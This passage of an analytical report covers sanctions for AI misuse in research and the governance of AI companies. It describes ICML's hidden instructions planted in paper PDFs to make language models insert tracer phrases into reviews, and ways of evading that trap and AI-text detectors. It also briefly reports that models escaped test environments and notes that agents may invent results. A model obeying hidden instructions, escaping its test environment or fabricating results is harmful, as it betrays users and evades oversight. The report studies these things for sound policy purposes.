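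If NIH detects the AI use after the award, it can refer the case to ORI and act on the grant without waiting for the outcome. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote the possible consequences, which include disallowed costs and suspension or termination of the grant. NSF asks applicants to explain their use of generative AI in the project description, and the University of Arizona warns its staff that NSF may flag a proposal for research misconduct if they omit this explanation.

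Most of these rules depend on someone recognising machine-written text. NIH can enforce its cap of six proposals just by counting them, so the cap is the only rule here that is almost certain to be enforced. But it restricts an honest applicant with seven good ideas as much as someone who generates proposals in bulk.

### Conferences that punish in bulk

Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences, which review thousands of papers within a few months. In 2026 these conferences became the most active enforcers of AI rules in science. One rejected the papers of 398 reviewers in a single round. By comparison, ORI published 343 cases of misconduct of all kinds from 1993 to 2023.

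| Venue | What it punished | How it detected it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | references that don't exist | software, then at least three people | rejection (part of 779 for all causes) |
| ICML 2026 | AI use by reviewers who had promised none | hidden instructions in the papers, then a person | rejection of the reviewer's own papers (497) |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | text substantially written by AI | AI-text detector, with authors' declarations and other submissions | rejection (178) or a demand for proof (123) |
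| ACL 2026 | references that don't exist | software, then human experts | rejection after acceptance (over 100) |
| arXiv | AI output that nobody checked | algorithm and readers' complaints | one-year suspension |

The first three are general machine-learning conferences, ACL is the main conference on computational linguistics, and arXiv is the largest preprint server.

Invented references are the easiest offence to prove. ICLR (2026) ran software that extracted the references from its 19,525 submissions and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The conference did not have to establish who or what had invented a reference. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

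At ACL, organisers found the problem only during final checks, after they had accepted the papers. They rejected more than 100, although some authors had probably booked their travel. The association's executive later required the papers to go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost a publication and some months but could try again.

Some researchers think even this is too harsh for a slip. An independent analysis found at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 with one or more invented references. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a blog post with a sarcastic title, describes the argument over whether to retract such papers or let their authors correct them. Readers may not learn much about the experiments from one false reference in fifty. But if a correction is the worst that can happen, authors have little reason to check their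 references before submitting.

### A trap for reviewers

ICML's operation, described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), is the cleverest of these, and its results are the most informative about deterrence. Reviewers could choose a policy that banned AI entirely or one that let them use it to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban.

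The organisers then added an instruction to each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a chatbot and copied the answer.

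The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) tied to 398 of these reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviewing. ICML removed 51 of the 506 from the reviewer pool because they had used AI in more than half their reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 0.0001 chance that the exercise wrongly flagged even one review. Misses were far more common, because models sometimes ignored the hidden instruction (most obeyed it over 80% of the time in tests) and a reviewer could defeat it by rewording the output or finding the hidden text. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people allowed to use AI, so the rate among people who had promised not to use it was higher.

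These reviewers had chosen the restriction or said they could accept it. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, a breach could get their own papers rejected. The existence of hidden instructions was public for almost the whole review period. At least 506 people still broke their promise in the most easily detected way, which suggests that they hadn't heard of the trap or didn't believe anyone would act on it. For that reason, a first round of punishment is often weak evidence about deterrence. The second round should provide better evidence because people will remember the 497 rejections.

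ICLR, by contrast, allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. An outside analysis classified 21% of some 75,800 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, according to daily.dev's summary of a *Nature* news story. In November 2025 ICLR had threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims. In an account published the following March, ICLR said it had run two detectors, had told the area chairs (senior organisers who oversee a group of papers) which reviews both had flagged, and would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews. The account gives no number for papers rejected under the November threat.

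ICLR had reason to be cautious. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-written text in a thousand, about the best reported rate, using it on 75,800 honest reviews would lead to about 76 false accusations.

### How good the text detectors are

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue a view, imposed penalties based on a detector's results. It required authors to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and to state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated.

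Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers when it used its default passages of 250 to 350 words. The organisers worried that one machine-written sentence might cause a long passage to be flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. They rejected every paper with a score of at least 90%. They also rejected papers above 80% if an author had several solo submissions with a high score or another rejected paper, and papers above 50% if the author had denied using AI or left the declaration blank. The remaining authors with papers between 80% and 90% had to produce a version history showing what they had written before the AI edited it.

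The lower threshold for people who declared nothing is a sensible feature, because it makes a false declaration costly. It caught 22 papers.

The evidence on errors is decent, but a penalty this large calls for more. Audits put Pangram's false-positive rate under 0.1%, or at most about one wrongly flagged paper among the 969. The organisers tested it on 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT existed, and none had half or more of its text flagged. Even with zero errors in 159 papers, the true rate could be nearly 2%, or about 18 of the 969.

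A worse worry is that Pangram might flag authors who wrote their own papers and used AI for permitted editing. The organisers tested 12 kinds of AI use, from proofreading to full generation, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted ones. But the test used only ten original passages.

The detector also misses a good deal of machine-written text. Of ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT, three scored below 90% under the 100-word setting. Someone who rewords a machine-written draft should evade the detector more often. Both weaknesses support ORI's advice to treat such tools' results as leads. A conference can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a misconduct case, because a wrongly rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere. However, authors normally could not appeal the 178 outright rejections.

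### arXiv's suspension and its cap

arXiv punishes authors for failing to check, whatever they intended. In May 2026 it clarified that it would suspend authors for a year on "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model produced. The examples that 404 Media quotes include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. After the year, arXiv may require work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before it lifts all restrictions, according to CERN Courier (2026).

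This is much easier to enforce than a rule about intent, but it mostly catches people who didn't reread their own paper, since anyone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references leaves no incontrovertible evidence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that integrity specialists praised the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI improves and users adapt.

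Other arXiv rules limit the number of submissions. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators couldn't keep up. From 1 October each author may submit at most two papers a month, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site citing a *Nature* report. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). There might have been more without the cap, and one month proves little. But a limit per author can't do much if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers.

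An earlier rule had a similar flaw. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the number written by AI. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI text was more common in reviews, but that there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers among ordinary research papers. The rule could halve the number of papers in one subfield, computers and society, while leaving most AI-generated papers unaffected.

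The main advantage of all these penalties is their speed. Conferences found, judged and punished offenders within one reviewing season. Ordinary publishers are slower. Retraction Watch notes that of 591 ethics cases reported to the engineering publisher IEEE in a year, 274 were still under investigation, and a typical retraction comes about a year and a half after publication.

### Disclosure rules and what authors disclose

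Most journals require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, usually a disclosure requirement. Estimated AI use in writing grew rapidly everywhere, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy.

He and Bu also searched the full texts of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. If only one paper in ten had used AI, roughly 1% of users disclosed it. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43%, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu did not show that the policies caused the rise.

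A journal author gains little by disclosing AI use and may fear that a reviewer will think less of the paper. An author who doesn't disclose it has close to no chance of being punished, because the editor has no reliable way to detect it. As with unenforced codes of conduct, most authors could know the rule and ignore it.

In mathematics, by contrast, the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In 6% of the August preprints, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

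The sixfold rise in four months is the best evidence against the view that disclosure needs enforcement. In late October, Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, was still urging mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed statements, so journals had not generally forced the change. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, opens the essay with his own disclosure, which lists the model he used and each task he gave it.

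Social pressure may have helped. In June a group of mathematicians signed a declaration proposing rules for AI (Sloman 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). In September De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked a week of new preprints in two fields for AI statements and set out to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Such a letter is a mild sanction, but it arrives within days and comes from a colleague who has read the paper and whose opinion matters.

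The rise in disclosure could also come almost entirely from greater use of AI. If 5% of mathematicians used AI in April and 40% in August, disclosure would have risen sharply even if they had become less candid. AI also became able to prove hard theorems during these months, and an author who got a proof from a model has more to explain than one who got help with grammar. Admitting it may also carry less stigma, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it.

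AI use rose fast in another NeurIPS track, for datasets and evaluations, where the share of submissions with at least half their text flagged by the AI detector Pangram went from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. To learn whether honesty has improved, researchers need to measure both disclosure and use in the same papers over time.

### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent can now run analyses, write them up and submit the paper with little supervision. If it invents a result, regulators and conferences can punish only people, because an agent loses nothing when it is debarred.

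NSF's definition of misconduct includes acts committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI tools, which closes the most obvious loophole. ICLR makes authors responsible for whatever their models produce, and ACL treats a machine-generated false citation as no better than an invented one. arXiv normally holds all co-authors who consented to a paper jointly responsible, but for collaborations of thousands it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration. None of these rules applies to the company that built the AI tool.

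The federal standard works badly for AI agents. An agent's owner is in much the same position as a laboratory head who doesn't check a student's data. The more work she delegates, the less she knows, and ORI's recklessness test protects her when she doesn't know. arXiv's rule has the opposite fault, because it lets arXiv suspend a careful co-author who trusted a colleague to check the work.

Published error rates could narrow the gap. Suppose tests showed that an agent invents a result in one run out of 50, and a researcher who has read this has it run 100 experiments. The chance that at least one result is invented is about 87%. If she publishes them all unchecked, a committee has good grounds to conclude that she knew of the risk and was indifferent to it. The error rate would have to come from rerunning the agent's experiments. Counts of papers with invented references can't replace it,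 because they combine the model's errors with the authors' failure to check, and a reference is far easier to check than a result.

Joint responsibility also gives co-authors who discover a problem late a reason to stay quiet, as retractions do. Sparing the co-author who reports the error would weaken that incentive and still leave everyone a reason to inspect the agent's work before submission.

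### What the record predicts

The history of misconduct sanctions suggests that different kinds of rule will have different results. The table gives a prediction for each kind and an observation that would count against it.

| Rule | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required, nobody checks | Most users in journals stay silent, unless their field comes to regard AI use as normal | Disclosure rises relative to estimated use in journals that adopt the rule, and not in similar journals without it |
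| Every paper screened for invented references, quick rejection | Invented references become rare at venues that screen; invented data do not | Screened venues improve no faster than unscreened ones |
| Ban on AI-written text, enforced by a detector | Scores fall faster than AI use, as authors learn to reword | Version histories from a random sample of low-scoring papers show mostly human drafting |
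| Federal misconduct findings for AI-generated data | Little general deterrence, because findings are so rare | Random audits find fabrication falling faster in federally funded research than in similar work outside ORI's authority |
| Caps on submissions | Fewer papers from the most prolific, little change in the total | Totals fall compared with servers that have no cap |

The prediction about references is the safest. References are almost certain to be screened, the penalty has real consequences, and authors can avoid it with an hour's work. The prediction also fits the Dutch survey, in which scientists who expected reviewers to catch bad practice were less likely to have committed fabrication or falsification, though that link may not be causal. Comparison with unscreened venues matters because newer models may invent fewer references anyway, and without it conferences would attribute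 that improvement to their penalties.

The prediction about disclosure is the least certain because of the evidence from mathematics. If disclosure there turns out to have grown faster than AI use, a norm can spread in months with hardly any formal punishment, which the older record on codes gives little reason to expect. This may still not apply to a biologist who used a chatbot to tidy a weak result, and who has the weak result to hide as well as the chatbot use.

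ICML is in the best position to test a rule directly. It assigned reviewers to its two policies partly at random so that it could compare the outcomes, and it has a detection method with almost no false accusations. If it runs its hidden-text trap again, it could remind a random half of the reviewers who accept the ban about the 497 rejections and tell the other half only the rule. A lower rate of AI use in the reminded group would be direct evidence of general deterrence, provided the organisers change the trap enough that reviewers can't learn to delete the hidden text.

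## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

ICML could punish reviewers who broke their promise not to use AI, because it decided whether to publish their papers. Nobody holds a similar power over an AI company that breaks a voluntary commitment. The company may get bad press or lose staff, but the commitment itself sets no penalty for breaking it.

Codes without penalties have a discouraging record. The ACM's code of ethics had no detectable effect on programmers' decisions, and misconduct policies without legal force show no clear effect on fraud. AI companies might still follow their codes better than scientists do. Only a handful of firms make the most capable models, and journalists, rivals and their own employees watch them closely, whereas most scientists work unobserved.

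### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous abilities ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
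- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever steals them run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- label AI-made sound and images;
- publish what their models can and can't do;
- research the risks to society;
- apply AI to major social problems.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that matched the best existing one.

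In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it must have before it continues. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. On paper this is the most demanding promise an AI company has made, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

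In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Three months later, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish the framework behind it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

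The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems. The hacking provision was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got out of the test environment.

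Trump's voluntary AI safety accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

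### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. It breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the original wording. The evidence came from documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For example, the companies had promised to protect children, but nobody had defined what would count as doing so.

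The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every listed risk | 2 |
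| Share information with government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies could satisfy the first of these with advertising and the second by belonging to a government-run consortium. The promises with little evidence behind them mostly cost money, restrict the business or involve work the public doesn't see. The promise to help citizens understand AI is an exception, since a public education scheme would be cheap and visible.

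Weight security did worst among the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.)

A zero means the team found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. The scores therefore reflect both conduct and openness, much as retraction counts reflect both fraud and detection. They also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies may already have been doing most of these things. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They recommend that signatories publish a report after six months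 on what they did about each promise.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, scored an average of 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help, since the forum publishes technical guidance, but its members are also the richest companies and have the largest safety teams. Signing the 2026 accord is not a reliable sign of a high past score. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but they had scored at least as well as two of the signatories, Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%).

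### Missed deadlines and rewritten frameworks

A promise to publish a safety framework by a set date is easier to check than a promise about security, but companies have still missed such deadlines. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would revise it within three months. It missed the May deadline, released the final version in August, and faced no formal consequence.

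Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that unilateral commitment with a more conditional one, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors continued.

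The central weakness of voluntary restraint is explicit in both changes. A company that holds back bears the whole loss, while its rivals get much of the benefit. Some rewriting is also reasonable, because nobody knew how to test for the dangers described in the first frameworks when they were written, and a company that could never amend its rules would write weaker ones.

A scientist under investigation can't edit the federal definition of fabrication, but an AI company can edit its own rules. Because it need never break them, a count of breaches would look reassuring even if the rules did little to restrain it. The timing of rule changes is a better measure. If a company loosens a threshold when its models are nowhere near it, the company may simply have learned something. If it does so just before releasing a model that would have crossed the threshold, the rule failed the only time it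 would have constrained the company.

### The chemical industry's code

The closest industrial precedent is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several disasters, above all the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes appear in industries the public sees as unsafe or unable to control themselves, a description that fits AI in 2026.

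Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms should do but set no targets for results. A firm had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", for instance, but decided how much to reduce. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the main study the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

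*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases whether or not they belong to any programme, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members on the same measure. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and product line, then recorded how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

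Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme.

King and Lenox are careful about claiming that membership made firms worse. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit.

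In two 2013 studies, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Membership raised toxic emissions by about 16% but cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. An accident makes the news and can close a plant, while a slow release of chemicals is only recorded in a government database. A code without sanctions may work where failure is conspicuous and harms the company even without a penalty.

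The association also changed the programme. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In his Tuck School of Business essay *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that gave the research a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. The critics' evidence apparently improved the code, but they had it only because the law forced every factory to publish its emissions. AI has no equivalent database of, for example, attempted thefts of model weights.

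Self-regulation worked much better in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few firms and little price competition. AI also has few firms, but it differs from the nuclear industry in most other respects.

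*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways companies can misuse a voluntary code. Bad performers may join for cover (adverse selection), members may sign and then do little (moral hazard), and outsiders may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing (free riding). The 2026 accord is particularly exposed to moral hazard because, like Responsible Care, it lists the structures a company should have but not what they must achieve. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls all work as designed even if they are too weak.

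### Why a voluntary promise may still be worth having

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The White House had seven signatures little more than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which set off much of the concern in 2023. In 2026, the six companies went from a signed accord to dated tasks in about nine weeks. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and AI models change substantially within a year.

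Voluntary rules also let companies find out what is practical. Nobody has much experience of auditing an AI developer's safety controls, so legislators writing a law today would have to guess what an auditor should examine. If six companies hire auditors and try different approaches, legislators can copy the approaches that work. Wang and colleagues make a similar point and add that companies under a legal mandate may concentrate on reducing their legal risk.

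Voluntary commitments can also become law. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and according to the 2026 accord, it may eventually make sense to codify its measures. The News International reports that draft state and federal rules already include internal controls and outside auditors. A company that has publicly signed a commitment will find it awkward to argue later that the same requirement is impossible to meet.

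This argument depends on legislation remaining a realistic possibility. According to King's essay, the programmes that work face outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation. If politicians treat a voluntary accord as a reason not to legislate, they remove some of the pressure on companies to keep it. This is a serious worry because Trump signed the accord while resisting calls for new safety rules.

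The most attractive claim for voluntary codes is that some companies will restrain themselves without any threat. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and argues that these companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. Two months later Anthropic acted on this argument.

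### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and better protection for its weights than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

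A six-week delay matters to a company in a close race. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. The decision is therefore decent evidence against the view that companies never give up anything without a threat. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because outsiders can't verify when Anthropic would otherwise have started, and the announcement itself brings some goodwill.

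The pause has a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic continues its research during the pause, using the models it already has.

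Anthropic also promised at the same time to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for every company. The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent of each other.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
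|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining pause | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

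That criticism is fair if the purpose is to delay dangerous capabilities by years. But Anthropic gave a narrower reason for the pretraining pause, which was to finish work on security and alignment. The length of the delay doesn't show whether the weights are safer in January than they were in November. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what standard Anthropic set and whether it met it. If Anthropic started in January without meeting its standard, outsiders might not know.

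Amodei heads the company that offers the best example of voluntary restraint, but he doesn't think self-restraint is enough. The proposals Lifland quotes from Amodei's November essay include mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and government power to block dangerous models.

### Which promises should hold

A company has a reason to keep a promise when

C < B + q × L

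where C is the cost of keeping it, B is what the company gains from keeping it anyway, q is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and L is the damage to the company if they do. This is Becker's calculation with reputation in place of punishment.

Suppose that hiring an auditor costs 1 unit and that breaking a promise to hire one would do 5 units of damage through bad publicity. Everybody will notice if a company has no auditor by the deadline, so q is close to 100% and the company hires one. Now suppose that protecting weights against a determined foreign government costs 20 units and that breaking a promise to do so would do 100 units of damage, but outsiders have only a 5% chance of finding out. The expected damage is 5, so concern for its reputation alone would not lead the company to spend the full 20. It will still spend something, because the weights are its most valuable property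 (B is large). But B leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, so the company's own interest will lead it to spend too little.

The evidence from science and the 2023 scores both fit this pattern. In science, conferences can enforce a ban on invented references because software can check every paper, but almost nobody obeys disclosure rules that editors can't verify. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December 2026 for parts of the accord, so the predictions can be stated in advance.

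| Promise | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Kept by all six, often by renaming a team that already exists |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Kept by nearly all, though some may not say what the auditor can see |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Kept, with few targets that an outsider could measure |
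| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Declared by all six, hard to verify unless they publish the text |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Some delays, since the companies promised only to aim for it |
| Auditor finishes its work | none | Slow, with summaries in place of full reports |
| Company fixes the faults the auditor finds | none | Unknown to outsiders in most cases |

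Completing the dated tasks would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Those tasks take little effort and are easy to see, and the accord's supporters and opponents alike would expect companies to complete them. If a company missed even these, that would be strong evidence that reputation doesn't restrain it.

Microsoft and Amazon allow a rough version of King and Lenox's comparison between members and non-members. If both hire outside auditors and publish standards on about the same schedule as the six signatories, the accord probably added little to existing pressure from the public and customers. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may copy the signatories because the accord raised expectations.

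The undated promises matter most. The prediction about them would be wrong if, by the end of 2027, most of the six had published an auditor's unfavourable findings along with the dates by which they fixed the problems. Unfavourable reports are damaging to publish and easy to withhold, and the record of scientists and chemical firms gives little reason to expect a company to release one without being forced to.

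## Enforced rules for AI companies

Unlike voluntary commitments, a law can give an outside body the power to demand documents and impose penalties. The European Commission has had both powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, and New York's becomes enforceable in January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent.

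### Who can punish an AI developer

EU legislators first meant the 2024 AI Act to cover only applications of AI, but they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared, as Bertuzzi explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Every developer of a general-purpose model must describe how it built the model and disclose copyrighted training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

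These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press notes. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers have signed it, though Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

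The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking their own framework is now illegal. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and may loosen them, even just before a release, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

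New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the differences. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

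Both states adopted much lower penalties than their legislators first proposed. California cut the maximum in its bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the Legislature. New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

At the federal level there are only proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of them. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Three House members released an outline of another safety bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,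 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The White House has also urged Congress to override state laws, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A developer deciding how much to spend on obeying SB 53 has to allow for the chance that the law won't last.

### What the maximum penalties are worth

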